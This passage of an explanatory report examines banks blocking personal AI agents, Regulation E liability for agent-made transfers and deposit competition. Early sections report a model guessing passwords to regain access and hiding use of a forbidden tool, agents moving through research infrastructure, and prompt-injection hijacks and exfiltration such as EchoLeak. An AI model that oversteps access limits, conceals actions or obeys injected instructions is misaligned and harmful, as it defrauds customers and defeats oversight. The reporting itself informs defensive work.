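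The Opus 5 system card describes smaller cases that are closer to a bank's situation. In one test, an early version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another way in that someone had left open. A nearly finished version used a tool its instructions had forbidden and didn't tell the user. Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored, though an agent may produce dozens of outputs per task.

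A bank that refuses an agent's login puts the agent in a similar position. A well-behaved agent would tell the customer that it couldn't get in. A more persistent one might try again from another browser or call the bank's customer service line. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason for banks to offer agents an approved way in rather than only blocking them. Agents may also become easier to trust in this respect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to exceed its limits or do things that are hard to reverse.

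### Theft from the agent's maker

If the company behind an agent stores bank passwords, thieves who break into its systems may be able to steal them. The thieves could then log in from their own computers, without the agent. One break-in could expose thousands of customers, including people who tried the agent once and forgot about it.

By early December 2026, no theft of bank passwords from a maker of personal agents had become public. But Meta fixed a flaw just before launch that could have let a Muse user into its internal databases, and OpenAI's models got into the company's research infrastructure. That infrastructure is probably separate from the computers that run customers' agents, so the incident doesn't show that customers' accounts were at risk. The lack of reported thefts is only mildly reassuring, because victims don't always notice. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's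 incidents had not detected the intrusions until they were contacted, according to CyberScoop.

A thief's options would depend on the product. A thief with a password stored by Muse may still need the bank's security code, while one who copied a saved ChatGPT session might not.

The banks' advice never to share a password is strongest against theft from an agent company, because thieves can't steal a password the company doesn't have. Blocking agents at the login page does much less, because a thief with a stolen password can log in through an ordinary browser and won't look like an agent to the bank. The block helps mainly if it persuades customers that storing their password with an agent is pointless.

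### Does read-only access remove the danger?

A connector with no payment function can't send money out of the account, even if a thief steals its token from the agent's maker. This makes it much safer than a password, whatever the model does.

But criminals can use the information. A caller who knows that a customer has $3,200 in checking and paid $900 in rent on Tuesday can sound convincingly like the bank, and may persuade the customer to move the money to a "safe" account. In the United States, someone who has the account and routing numbers can also try to set up a withdrawal. The risk therefore depends partly on whether a connector shares the full account number, which an agent doesn't need to report a balance.

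A hijacked agent also needs a way to send the information out, and personal agents usually have several. Anthropic warns that prompt injection is especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and take actions. An agent with read-only access to a bank account and permission to send email can do both. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let hidden instructions extract data without the user doing anything. No comparable leak of bank data through a personal agent is publicly known.

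An agent with read-only access can also cost a customer money by making a mistake. If it reports a balance of $1,000 but overlooks a $900 rent payment that is about to go out, the customer may spend the money and pay an overdraft fee, though that is much less than losing the whole balance.

The banks' restrictions also don't cover a kind of scam for which there is some of the clearest evidence. The website that Zscaler studied asked for payment by card or cryptocurrency, so an agent could have paid the scammers without logging in to a bank. A single-use card number would have limited the loss to the first $3.

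### Does human approval work?

Approval works best when the customer already knows what the payment details should be. Someone who expects a $140 electricity bill has a good chance of noticing a request for $1,400, but probably wouldn't notice a change to the electricity company's account number, because few people know it.

Small payments are even harder to stop. In the scams Zscaler found, the scammers asked for $1 to $5. Amit Banker, the company's director of security research, told SC Media that the low amounts may be "small enough to avoid triggering fraud alerts or raising user suspicion". They would also fit within the spending limits people typically set for agents. The fake software site showed human visitors the same payment request, so the scammers evidently expected some people to pay knowingly. A customer who had asked an agent to install the software could easily approve a $3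 license.

An approval request is also much more useful if the bank or the wallet writes it from the actual payment details. A hijacked agent that writes the request itself can tell the customer that $140 is going to the electricity company when the money is going elsewhere. This is one of the better arguments for Moynihan's view that a person should authorize money leaving an account, provided the person does so in the bank's app and not only in Meta's.

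Little direct evidence shows how often people approve an agent's payments without reading them. Meta limits its approval requests because of this risk, but it isn't known to have published how many of them customers refuse. OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face break-in suggests that even professionals can misjudge a warning. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents. The staff on duty traced it to an improvised message board that the agents were using to move through the network, and decided that the test didn't need to stop. This is only one case, and the staff were judging an unfamiliar technical problem, which is harder than checking a bill. But they were trained for the job and were looking at a real warning, while a customer may be approving a payment in line at the supermarket.

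Anthropic's filters, by contrast, have a measured effect and don't require a person to judge each action. A bank that relied on approval alone would therefore be choosing the safeguard with less evidence that it works. Approval is still worth having for large or unusual payments, since a filter can't detect that the customer meant to pay a different Alex.

A customer's approval does not always prevent fraud. Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In many such cases, the victim personally approved the payment because a criminal had told a convincing story. There is still no publicly confirmed case of an outside agent causing a loss from a US or Canadian bank account. On the available evidence, customers in late 2026 faced a much greater risk from phone scams than from Muse.

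If an attacker finds a trick that works on the model behind a popular agent, it may work against a large share of that agent's users on the same day, before the maker can fix it. People, by contrast, fall for scams one at a time and for different reasons. Agents might still be harder to fool than their owners. Of the 26 models Zscaler tested, 22 didn't pay the fake software site, though the researchers didn't test how many people would have paid.

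## Who bears the loss when an agent moves money wrongly?

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 and Regulation E, the CFPB rule that implements it, cover most electronic transfers from personal checking and savings accounts, including debit card payments and transfers that customers make on their bank's website. Under these rules, the bank must absorb most of the loss from an unauthorized transfer, but "unauthorized" has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday speech.

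A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021). However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave an "access device" to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized. An access device is a card, a PIN or any other means of starting a transfer, so a bank password almost certainly qualifies.

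The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the official commentary on the regulation, applies this exception to family members and co-workers. If a customer gives her brother her debit card and PIN to withdraw $100 and he takes $500, she is "fully liable" for the $500, because she chose to trust him and the bank couldn't know what she had told him. A bank could make much the same argument about a customer who gives Muse a password. The exception doesn't apply when someone gets the card or password through fraud or robbery, so those transfers are still unauthorized.

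### How much can the customer lose?

When a transfer is unauthorized, the customer's share depends on how quickly they report the problem. The limits appear in the eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, from the online edition of US federal regulations:

- A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card or password is lost or stolen pays at most $50.
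- A customer who takes longer pays at most $500.
- If an unauthorized transfer appears on a statement and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, there is no limit on later losses that a timely report would have prevented.

The $500 is a ceiling, and many customers who report late would pay less. In an example from the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a thief steals a card on Monday, and the customer knows at once but waits until Friday to report it. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer pays $500. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer pays $150, because no more than $50 of Tuesday's loss counts.

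The bank has to investigate promptly, without waiting for the customer to send more information, and correct an error within one business day of finding it. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, notes in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that the bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. That could be difficult with an agent, since the bank can't see the customer's instructions. The exception makes this less of a problem, because it requires the bank to show that the customer handed over the password, not what the customer then asked the agent to do.

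The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which advocates for low-income consumers, told Congress that when some customers reported a transfer, their banks credited the disputed amount and then froze it, or the whole account, within hours.

### Can software be a "person"?

Lexaris's copy of Regulation E defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", and an AI model is neither. A customer who gave their password only to Muse might therefore conclude that the exception can't apply, because they never gave it to a person, and that the bank must refund Muse's mistakes.

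The problem with this argument is that the definition of an unauthorized transfer also requires a "person" other than the customer to have initiated it. If Muse isn't a person, a court might treat the transfer as the customer's own, just as it would treat a payment the customer made through a web browser. The customer would then have no protection.

A court could instead look to the company behind the agent. Meta is a corporation, so it is a person under the regulation, and a customer who stores a bank password with Muse has arguably given it to Meta. In that case the exception applies, and the customer bears the loss if Muse goes beyond its instructions. This reading fits ChatGPT less well, because OpenAI says it doesn't keep the password. It hardly fits OpenClaw running on the customer's own machine, because the password may never have reached a company.

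Both readings leave the customer paying for an agent's honest mistake. The choice between them matters more when a criminal interferes.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this question the law has settled. The law firm Goodwin, which advises many financial technology companies, calls the question between customer and bank "largely settled" in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Goodwin argues that customers who hand their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are generally responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear how the exception applies to agents. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that they may unwittingly cover agents' mistakes. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law. Goodwin is probably right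 about ordinary mistakes but too confident about hijacked agents. No US court is known to have ruled on a bank transfer made by a personal AI agent.

### One $2,000 transfer, four ways to go wrong

Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to a personal checking account at a US bank and asks it to send $2,000 to their landlord. Instead, the $2,000 goes by ordinary electronic transfer to a stranger, who withdraws it. The table shows how the loss would probably be divided between the customer and the bank.

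| What went wrong | Who probably pays | Customer's share | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a clear instruction | The customer | $2,000 | Fairly certain |
| Hidden text hijacked the agent | The customer at first, but a legal challenge could succeed | $2,000, or as little as $50 | Very uncertain |
| Thieves stole the password from the agent's maker | The bank | Usually $50 at most, or up to $500 after a late report | Fairly certain |
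| The customer had already told the bank to cut the agent off | The bank | Nothing | Fairly certain, if the customer can prove it |

If the agent misreads the instruction, the customer's best remaining argument is that Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer. Lande raises this possibility with the example of an AI system that ordered $222 worth of chicken nuggets at McDonald's. But the bank in the $2,000 case sent the money exactly where the login session told it to, so it is hard to call the transfer incorrect. Lande also notes that customers would have to show they received no benefit. That would be easy here, because a payment to a stranger gives the customer nothing, unlike an order of nuggets. But it wouldn't be enough, since the customer still gave the agent the password. The customer could ask the stranger to return the money, but this only works if the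 bank can find the stranger and there is money left.

The loss is hardest to assign when an attacker hijacks the agent. Suppose a fake email in the landlord's name contains hidden text with new account details, and the agent follows it. The bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access and that the agent exceeded its authority. The customer can argue that the attacker, whom nobody had authorized, initiated the transfer through the agent.

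One of the CFPB's examples supports the customer. If a thief hacks into someone's phone and uses its mobile wallet to send money, the transfer is unauthorized, even though the customer chose to set up the wallet. An attacker who hijacks an agent also takes over software that already has access. But the attack also resembles a scam in which a criminal tricks customers into sending the money themselves, and banks generally treat such payments as authorized. A court might therefore ask whether the attacker controlled the agent or merely deceived it, which is difficult to determine in a prompt injection attack.

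A lawsuit against Capital One gives some support to the customer's case. According to the National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act*, a man named Green gave his account information to a fraudster, and the bank argued that he had done so voluntarily. The court let his claim go ahead because the fraudster had gotten access under false pretenses. It distinguished this from access that a customer grants legitimately and later revokes. In the $2,000 case, however, the customer gave the password to a real company and the fraud came later, so the bank could say that the access was legitimate. It would probably refuse a refund at first, and many people wouldn't sue over $2,000.

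If thieves steal the password from the agent's maker, the customer is in a much better position. In almost the same situation, described by the CFPB, a customer shares account details with a merchant, lender or employer, and a criminal hacks into that company's computers and uses the details to send money from the customer's account. The CFPB considers this transfer unauthorized, since the customer never gave the details to the thief.

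The two days start when the customer learns of the theft, which may be when the agent's maker announces it. If the customer learns on a Monday and reports it by Wednesday night, they pay at most $50 and the bank covers at least $1,950. If the thief takes the $2,000 on Thursday and the customer waits until Friday to report the theft, the customer may have to pay $500. Sharing the password was careless, but Regulation E doesn't let a bank charge a customer more for negligence.

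In the last version, the customer has told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers, so the exception no longer applies. The $2,000 left the account after that warning, so the customer shouldn't owe even the first $50. Courts also have a reason to be wary of treating an agent as a mere tool, because if every transfer by the agent were the customer's own, telling the bank to stop accepting them would achieve nothing.

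However, the customer must warn the bank itself, because disconnecting the account in Meta's app doesn't notify it. Regulation E lets customers report a stolen card in person, by phone or in writing, and the same methods should work for an agent, though a written message is easier to prove later. The customer should also change the password, since the bank may not recognize the agent if it logs in again. If the customer leaves the agent running with a standing instruction to pay the rent, the bank can argue that the agent still had authority.

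The rules are different for wire transfers and credit cards. Wire transfers fall under state law, and according to Goodwin, the customer generally has to accept even an unauthorized wire if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to. The customer could therefore lose much more if a thief sent the $2,000 by wire. Credit cards are safer for the customer because federal law limits the loss from unauthorized use to $50, and the big card networks promise to charge nothing. An agent with permission to use the card may still count as authorized, but the customer can dispute charges for goods that never arrived or that they didn't accept. Goodwin says the merchant usually bears the loss in those disputes.

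### Can a bank's terms take the protection away?

A bank can forbid its customers to share passwords, but it can't use that rule to reduce their rights under the EFTA, which bars any agreement from waiving a right it gives consumers. The CFPB has addressed a term very much like the ones banks were adopting in late 2026. According to a law firm's copy of the CFPB's FAQs, a bank can't rely on an agreement that removes Regulation E's liability protections from customers who share account information with a third party. The FAQs are guidance, and a court could disagree with them, but the ban on waivers is in the Act itself. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, likewise tells banks that they can't increase a customer's liability by agreement.

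The effect of the new terms depends on how the loss happened. If an agent misreads an instruction, the customer probably has to pay even without the terms, which only repeat what the law already implies. If thieves steal the password from Meta, a term that makes the customer pay the full $2,000 should be unenforceable. The hijacked agent is again the difficult case. The regulation determines whether the transfer was unauthorized, so the bank's contract can't settle that question.

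Banks can also use their terms to refuse to serve an agent or to close an account. Some banks promise customers more protection than the law requires, and Regulation E holds them to those promises. A bank could withdraw the extra protection from customers who share passwords, as long as it kept the legal minimum in place.

The terms, and the banks' warnings about liability, may also discourage people from making valid claims. The warnings are accurate when an agent misreads an instruction, but a customer who remembers only "you are liable" might not ask for a refund after a theft, even though the bank would owe them nearly all of the money. Regulators have good reason to examine the wording, and some are doing so, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). No regulator is known to have found that a bank's terms on agents broke the law.

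### What do agent makers accept?

A customer who can't recover the $2,000 from the bank might try the company that made the agent, but its terms are unlikely to help. Robinhood's accounts for agents keep the money separate from the customer's other funds, allow hard spending limits and have a button that shuts the agent off. But Robinhood also "puts the risk squarely on the user", according to American Banker. These controls at least limit the size of a mistake, so putting the risk on the user is more defensible than it would be if the agent had access to a whole checking account.

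OpenAI's general terms in 2025 limited its liability to a customer to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Meta's general terms had a similar limit. If the same limit applies to Muse, a customer on the free plan could recover at most $100 of the $2,000, and one who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. Courts don't always enforce such limits, but the Consumer Bankers Association notes that most online services also require arbitration and restrict class actions. Participants at a symposium it held in 2025 doubted that many customers would pursue small claims.

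The legal basis for a claim against the maker is also unsettled. A human agent, such as a real estate agent, owes the client loyalty and care, but it isn't clear that software can owe anyone a legal duty. A customer could instead sue the maker for breaking its contract or selling a defective product. Goodwin expects such cases to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. It gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within the user's stated limits but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer in the $2,000 case has a better claim than this traveler because the customer named the right payee and the agent didn't follow that instruction.

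Some agent makers may have duties that their terms of service can't remove. Under Regulation E, a company that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers counts as a financial institution, even if it isn't a bank. The CFPB applies this to some mobile wallets. An agent maker that offers its own wallet for debit card payments might therefore have to investigate errors and refund unauthorized transfers. The maker of an agent that only logs in with a customer's bank password probably wouldn't fall under this rule, since the bank issued the password.

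Faulkner reports that 39% of the fraud and risk leaders in Darwinium's survey would hold the AI provider responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Another 20% chose the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank. Many respondents worked for banks or merchants, so they had a reason to prefer that someone else pay. Their most common answer differs greatly from the current position, in which the customer and the bank dispute the loss and the AI provider risks little.

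### What bankers and consumer advocates want

The Consumer Bankers Association argued in January 2026 that agents expose gaps in the law. Its main example is the access-device exception. If sharing a password, or even a digital key for a connector, counts as giving somebody an access device, customers could be left without the liability limits they expect. The association also warned that agents might send payments by cryptocurrency or other new routes with weaker protections, and might favor merchants that pay the agent's maker. It complained that regulators examine banks regularly but usually deal with AI developers only after something goes wrong.

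The Consumer Bankers Association did not ask banks to take on more of the losses. It stressed in *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI* that it was not calling for immediate new regulation. In the white paper, it suggests that banks, merchants and AI companies could write private rules, as the card networks did, and lists certification for agents as one option. Only a small minority at its symposium favored legislation. The association described the gap fairly and explained clearly how customers could lose out, which is notable for a bankers' group. But its members would benefit from rules that made AI companies pay, and under present law they can refuse many claims while they wait for such rules.

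Consumer advocates' proposals differ from the white paper, though they haven't answered it point by point. In August 2026, the National Consumer Law Center told Congress that consumer protection law "plainly applies" whether or not a company uses AI. It opposed safe harbors for the industry and asked Congress to watch closely how the law worked for agents. In January, Jodie Kelley, the chief executive of a payments trade group, had similarly testified that many existing principles, including liability, apply to agents, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026). Consumer Reports thinks existing law needs more work because it largely assumes that a person starts each transaction. It wants lawmakers to rethink consent, authorization and liability before agents are widespread.

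Preserving existing law would protect a customer whose password was in a stolen database, but it would do little for one whose agent chose the wrong payee. In earlier written testimony on payment fraud, the National Consumer Law Center (2025) went further. It called for updating the EFTA, suggested Britain as an example and argued for splitting losses between the sending and receiving institutions. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the two banks sharing the cost equally. An American in the same position often gets nothing. The British rule doesn't cover a payment that simply goes to the wrong person, so it wouldn't help when an agent misreads an instruction. It might help with a hijacked agent, if tricking the agent counts as tricking the customer.

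### Canada relies more on contracts

Canada has no single equivalent of Regulation E. For credit cards, the federal Bank Act limits a customer's liability for unauthorized use to C$50, unless the customer was grossly negligent in protecting the card or its details. For debit cards, banks follow the voluntary Canadian Code of Practice for Consumer Debit Card Services. Customers don't pay for losses beyond their control, but they can be liable if they voluntarily disclose their PIN. The code covers cards and PINs used at cash machines and shop terminals, so it gives little guidance on a transfer that an agent makes through a bank's website.

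For such transfers, the contract between the customer and the bank matters most. Large Canadian banks generally promise to reimburse unauthorized online transactions if customers keep their passwords secret. A customer who gave the password to an agent has broken that condition and would probably bear the C$2,000 loss if the agent misread an instruction or an attacker hijacked it. The customer might also bear the loss if thieves stole the password from the agent's maker, the case in which Canada differs most from the United States. A customer who had told the bank to block the agent would have a stronger claim, but how much stronger would depend on the contract.

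These conditions make it more plausible that the legal liability mentioned in RBC's staff memo was at least partly its customers'.

A Canadian customer who disagrees with the bank must first complain to it, and the bank has 56 days to deal with the complaint. After that, the customer can go to the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments for free. The ombudsman can recommend a refund but can't force the bank to give one.

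## Are the banks also protecting their cheap deposits?

An AI agent that can pay a bill can also move a customer's savings to a bank that pays more interest. Large US banks hold huge sums in accounts that pay little or no interest, and they would lose money if many customers used agents to move their savings. The Business Index asks in *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026) whether Dimon's warning was a public service announcement or the work of "a very well-paid bodyguard".

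According to Albu, when US lenders restricted agents in October, they were telling regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products. The banks were clearly worried about losing deposits, but it is harder to establish whether that worry influenced their decision to block agents, which they explained by fraud, security and liability.

### How a bank earns from an idle balance

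A bank uses the money in its customers' accounts to make loans and buy bonds, and keeps the difference between what it earns and what it pays those customers. Suppose a customer leaves $10,000 in a checking account that pays 0.1% a year, and the bank lends the money at 4%. The bank collects $400 a year and pays the customer $10. Out of the remaining $390, the bank has to pay for its app, branches and fraud department. When interest rates rise, the bank can earn more on its loans without paying the customer more.

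Banks can keep deposits cheap because few customers leave. *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits* (Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 900 banks, found that only 5–15% of depositors open a new account each year. More accounts close because the customer moved or died than because the customer found a better rate. The study estimates that this "sleepiness" accounts for 57% of what deposits are worth to the average bank.

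The Becker Friedman Institute's *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits*, a summary of the same research, puts the average markup on deposits at 0.31 percentage points when interest rates are near zero and 1.27 points when short-term rates reach 5%. On a $10,000 deposit, that is $31 or $127 a year. When rates are high, banks with large market shares keep their deposit rates low and profit from customers who stay anyway, while smaller banks compete for the customers who shop around. Agents would therefore threaten the largest banks most. This may be another reason some smaller banks were giving agents access to accounts while JPMorgan was blocking them.

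### What would a household gain?

An agent could shop around for better interest rates, which most depositors never do. Each morning it could read the checking balance, estimate what the customer needs for upcoming bills and move the rest to whichever account pays the most, then bring the money back before the rent is due. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, imagines this happening in milliseconds. An agent might decide that fast, but ordinary transfers between US banks often take a day or more, and a new bank has to check the customer's identity before it opens an account.

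On September 27, 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, warned in *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* that banks could lose much of the cheap money that funds their lending if every household used an agent to get the best return on its cash. He wrote that this would be a problem for the whole financial system, but he did not predict that every household would use an agent this way. He compared the national average rate on checking accounts, 0.1%, with accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. One of his examples was SoFi, an online financial company that pays 4.5%, according to 金融界. Apollo competes with banks as a lender and sells investments to savers, so it has an interest in the subject.

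A household that moved $10,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 3.3% would earn an extra $320 a year before tax. At 5%, it would earn an extra $490. If it kept $4,000 in checking for bills and moved only $6,000, it would gain between $192 and $294.

The household could get most of this without an agent by opening a savings account once and moving the spare cash there. Moving the money every day to whichever account pays the most adds very little, since the difference between 4.3% and 4.5% on $6,000 is $12 a year. An agent would be useful mainly because it could get people to make that first move, which most of them have put off for years.

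### Would it really cost the banks $47 billion?

Coverage of Slok's warning often includes a much larger number, the $1.6 trillion in deposits on which JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together pay no interest. Those deposits equal 16% of the three banks' liabilities, and paying 3% on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year. These figures don't seem to come from Apollo. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) attributes the $1.6 trillion to the *Financial Times*.

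The arithmetic is right, since 3% of $1.6 trillion is $48 billion and the difference from $47 billion is probably due to rounding. Albu adds that $47 billion is close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings. Those earnings are profit after tax, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了* (2026), a Chinese news report. This makes the comparison somewhat misleading, because banks can deduct interest from their taxable income. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the extra interest would reduce their after-tax profits by about $37 billion, which is still more than a third of the total.

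But the three banks would pay $47 billion only if they had to give 3% on every dollar that now earns no interest. Some of that money belongs to companies, which often leave it at a bank in return for lower fees, and households need some of theirs for bills. The table assumes that households own half of the $1.6 trillion and that half of their money is idle. Both shares are guesses, used to show how much the result depends on them.

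| Who gets 3% | Amount | Cost to the three banks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every household and company, on every dollar | $1.6 trillion | $48 billion |
| Every household, on idle cash only | $400 billion | $12 billion |
| Half of households, on idle cash only | $200 billion | $6 billion |
| One household in ten, on idle cash only | $40 billion | $1.2 billion |

One household in ten is within the range Egan and colleagues found for the share of people who open a new account in a year. But people with large balances have the most to gain from an agent, so the first tenth of households to use one might hold more than a tenth of the money.

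Mukherjee cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that agents put at risk $65 billion of the net interest income banks earn on retail and commercial deposits. The figure appears to be worldwide, which suggests $47 billion for three American banks is close to a worst case. McKinsey has also estimated that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts in Britain, according to The Business Index.

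The cost also depends on how the banks respond. If one household in ten moved its idle cash, the three banks could replace the $40 billion by borrowing at 3%, for $1.2 billion a year. Raising the rate for every household to keep that cash would cost $12 billion. Letting the cash go, or offering a better rate only to customers who ask, would be cheaper.

### What happened when saving became easy in China

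In China, a popular app has already made it easy to move idle cash. Alipay, a payment app that people already used, added Yu'e Bao, a money market fund, which invests savers' cash in safe short-term debt. Savers could put in as little as 0.1 yuan, or about one US cent.

Buchak, Hu and Wei, in *FinTech as a Financial Liberator*, compared banks according to how widely people in their areas had taken up the fund. The banks whose customers were more exposed to it lost more deposits and grew more slowly. They responded by offering similar products at market rates. Columbia Business School's *Fintech Liberator* says the data covered 145 banks with more than 70% of the country's bank branches, so this was not just a story about a few weak lenders. There was also no evidence that the banks turned to riskier lending to make up for their more expensive funding, according to Luohan Academy's *FinTech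 as a Financial Liberator*. (Luohan Academy is a research institute founded by Alibaba, whose affiliate Ant Group runs Alipay.)

American banks can't expect exactly the same result. China capped the interest that banks could pay on household savings, so Yu'e Bao offered a return that an ordinary deposit legally couldn't match. Americans have had access to market rates for decades, and many have never bothered to move their money. An agent would save them effort but wouldn't offer a return they couldn't already get, so fewer of them might respond. American banks seem more likely to react as the Chinese banks did. Those banks lost deposits, paid savers more and went on lending.

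### Could agents cause a bank run?

A bank would lose some profit if savers gradually moved to better rates, but a sudden rush of withdrawals could destroy it. Slok's title refers to a bank run, but his note mostly describes savers looking for better rates. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money*, argues that agents threaten profits long before they threaten deposits, because most of the cash never leaves the banking system. Money that moves from a Chase checking account to an online bank is still a bank deposit, although Chase has lost it.

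Egan and colleagues found that customers' sleepiness significantly reduced the probability of bank defaults during the turmoil of 2023, when several US banks failed. If agents made depositors more alert, banks would lose some of that protection. Fair Observer says technology has already had this effect, citing Wharton School research that links faster payments to depositors who move their money more readily.

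*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, September 2026) tested how AI depositors behave when a bank may be in trouble. The study simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, all controlled by the same AI model. In each of twelve rounds, every depositor chose its probability of withdrawing. The bank would survive if the depositors stayed, but each withdrawal weakened it because it paid first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount.

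The simulated bank failed in 77% of the runs. With four of the seven models tested, it failed every time, although nobody had told the agents to cause a collapse. The failure rate fell to 26% when the agents could form a coalition and promise to leave their money in the bank. These rates can't be used to predict how often real banks would fail, because the researchers deliberately put their bank near the point between survival and failure and ran each model only five times in each condition. Real depositors would also use different models. But the experiment shows that agents that each protect their own user can together ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived.

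US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so most households have little reason to withdraw in a panic. Companies often hold more than that, and Todd Phillips, an assistant professor at Georgia State University, notes that they can use agents for financial tasks too. If many of a bank's uninsured depositors used the same model, one worrying press release could lead their agents to withdraw on the same afternoon. Even without agents, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023.

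US law already restricts a similar business. Deposit brokers place other people's money in banks, often wherever it earns most, and regulators worry because this money can leave quickly. Banks with weak capital therefore face limits on accepting it. However, the law exempts agents whose primary purpose is something other than placing deposits, which would probably include Muse because it also shops for its users. The rules also work only if a bank knows that a broker is involved, which it might not if the money came from an account in the customer's own name.

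None of this is likely to happen soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and customer inertia stand in the way of a mass sweep. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thinks Slok may be early, but not by much. By early December, no bank was known to have reported a noticeable loss of deposits to agents.

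### The banks' own tools

While it was blocking outside agents, JPMorgan was building Smart Cash, a tool meant to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products (PYMNTS). Slok expects outside agents to provide much the same service, but with Smart Cash the money stays at JPMorgan. The bank would earn less on cash moved out of checking, but it would keep the customers and could earn fees on their investments. If customers have to sign up for the tool, the bank can also keep paying no interest to those who don't.

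JPMorgan objected to outside agents that log in with a customer's password. Smart Cash doesn't need the password, so offering it is consistent with that objection, though it would undercut a broader claim that letting software move customers' money is too dangerous. If Smart Cash moves money only between a customer's own accounts at the bank, a thief who tricked it couldn't use it to pay himself. JPMorgan can also test the software, inspect its records and switch it off. Smart Cash is therefore safer than Muse with a password, and it also protects JPMorgan's business.

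Schwab was rolling out its own tool, called Charley, according to PYMNTS. Its relevance here depends on whether it can move idle cash to somewhere that pays more. Schwab took a more revealing step in September, about three weeks before it announced its block, when it gave independent financial advisers a higher-yielding option for their clients' cash. *RIAs working with Schwab get higher-yielding option for clients' cash* (Shaw, 2026) presents this as a way to keep clients' cash at the firm as AI threatens the lucrative business of managing it. Schwab was therefore already competing for this money by paying more for it.

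Outside experts recommend similar steps. 华尔街见闻 quotes Christoph Stegmeier, a senior partner at the consulting firm Simon-Kucher, who thinks banks should make their deposits harder to replace, such as through loyalty programs and better loan rates for savers. Mukherjee thinks banks that supply their own agents can keep both the customer and the deposits, at least with corporate clients. This is good business advice, but it also gives a bank a reason to make its own agent work better than anyone else's.

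### Security or deposits?

The critics' case doesn't depend on the exact amount. In *Wall Street Just Admitted The Economy Relies On Theft*, Sirota (2026) treats Slok's warning as a confession that the financial system depends on underpaying savers. "Theft" is too strong, because customers are free to leave, and they get payment services in return for the low rate. But Sirota has a point, because if banks would be in trouble once customers got a competitive rate, those customers are paying for the banks' stability, mostly without knowing it.

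华尔街见闻 goes further and calls the fear of losing deposits the main reason for the October restrictions. But it quotes Dimon and Moynihan giving only their usual public reasons, which doesn't establish the claim. Their silence about deposits doesn't settle the matter either, because executives would be unlikely to announce that they were blocking agents to keep deposit rates low.

Security and liability are enough to explain why a bank would refuse an agent that uses a customer's password. Banks objected to shared passwords long before anybody worried about agents moving savings. In October they blocked agents that log in as the customer but still let approved connectors read balances. Amazon and Delta also turned agents away, and they have no deposits to protect. The timing of the block doesn't show whether the banks were more worried about security or deposits, because Muse's release made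 both concerns more pressing.

The block is also a poor way to keep deposits from leaving. A Chase customer who opens a savings account elsewhere can usually ask the new bank to pull money from Chase, using the Chase account number. If the new bank allowed it, an agent could arrange this on that bank's website without logging in to Chase. If JPMorgan mainly wanted to keep its customers' cash, it would have to make these transfers harder too. No large US bank is known to have done so because of agents.

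The security argument is weaker, however, against an agent that uses an approved connector and can send money only to an account in the customer's own name. A hijacked agent couldn't pay a stranger, and a mistake would usually be easy to reverse, but the bank would still lose the deposit. How a bank treats these transfers is therefore a good test of its motive. A bank concerned mainly with security should be willing to allow them once it can verify who owns the receiving account, while a bank concerned mainly with deposits would allow them only between accounts at that bank, as Smart Cash does.

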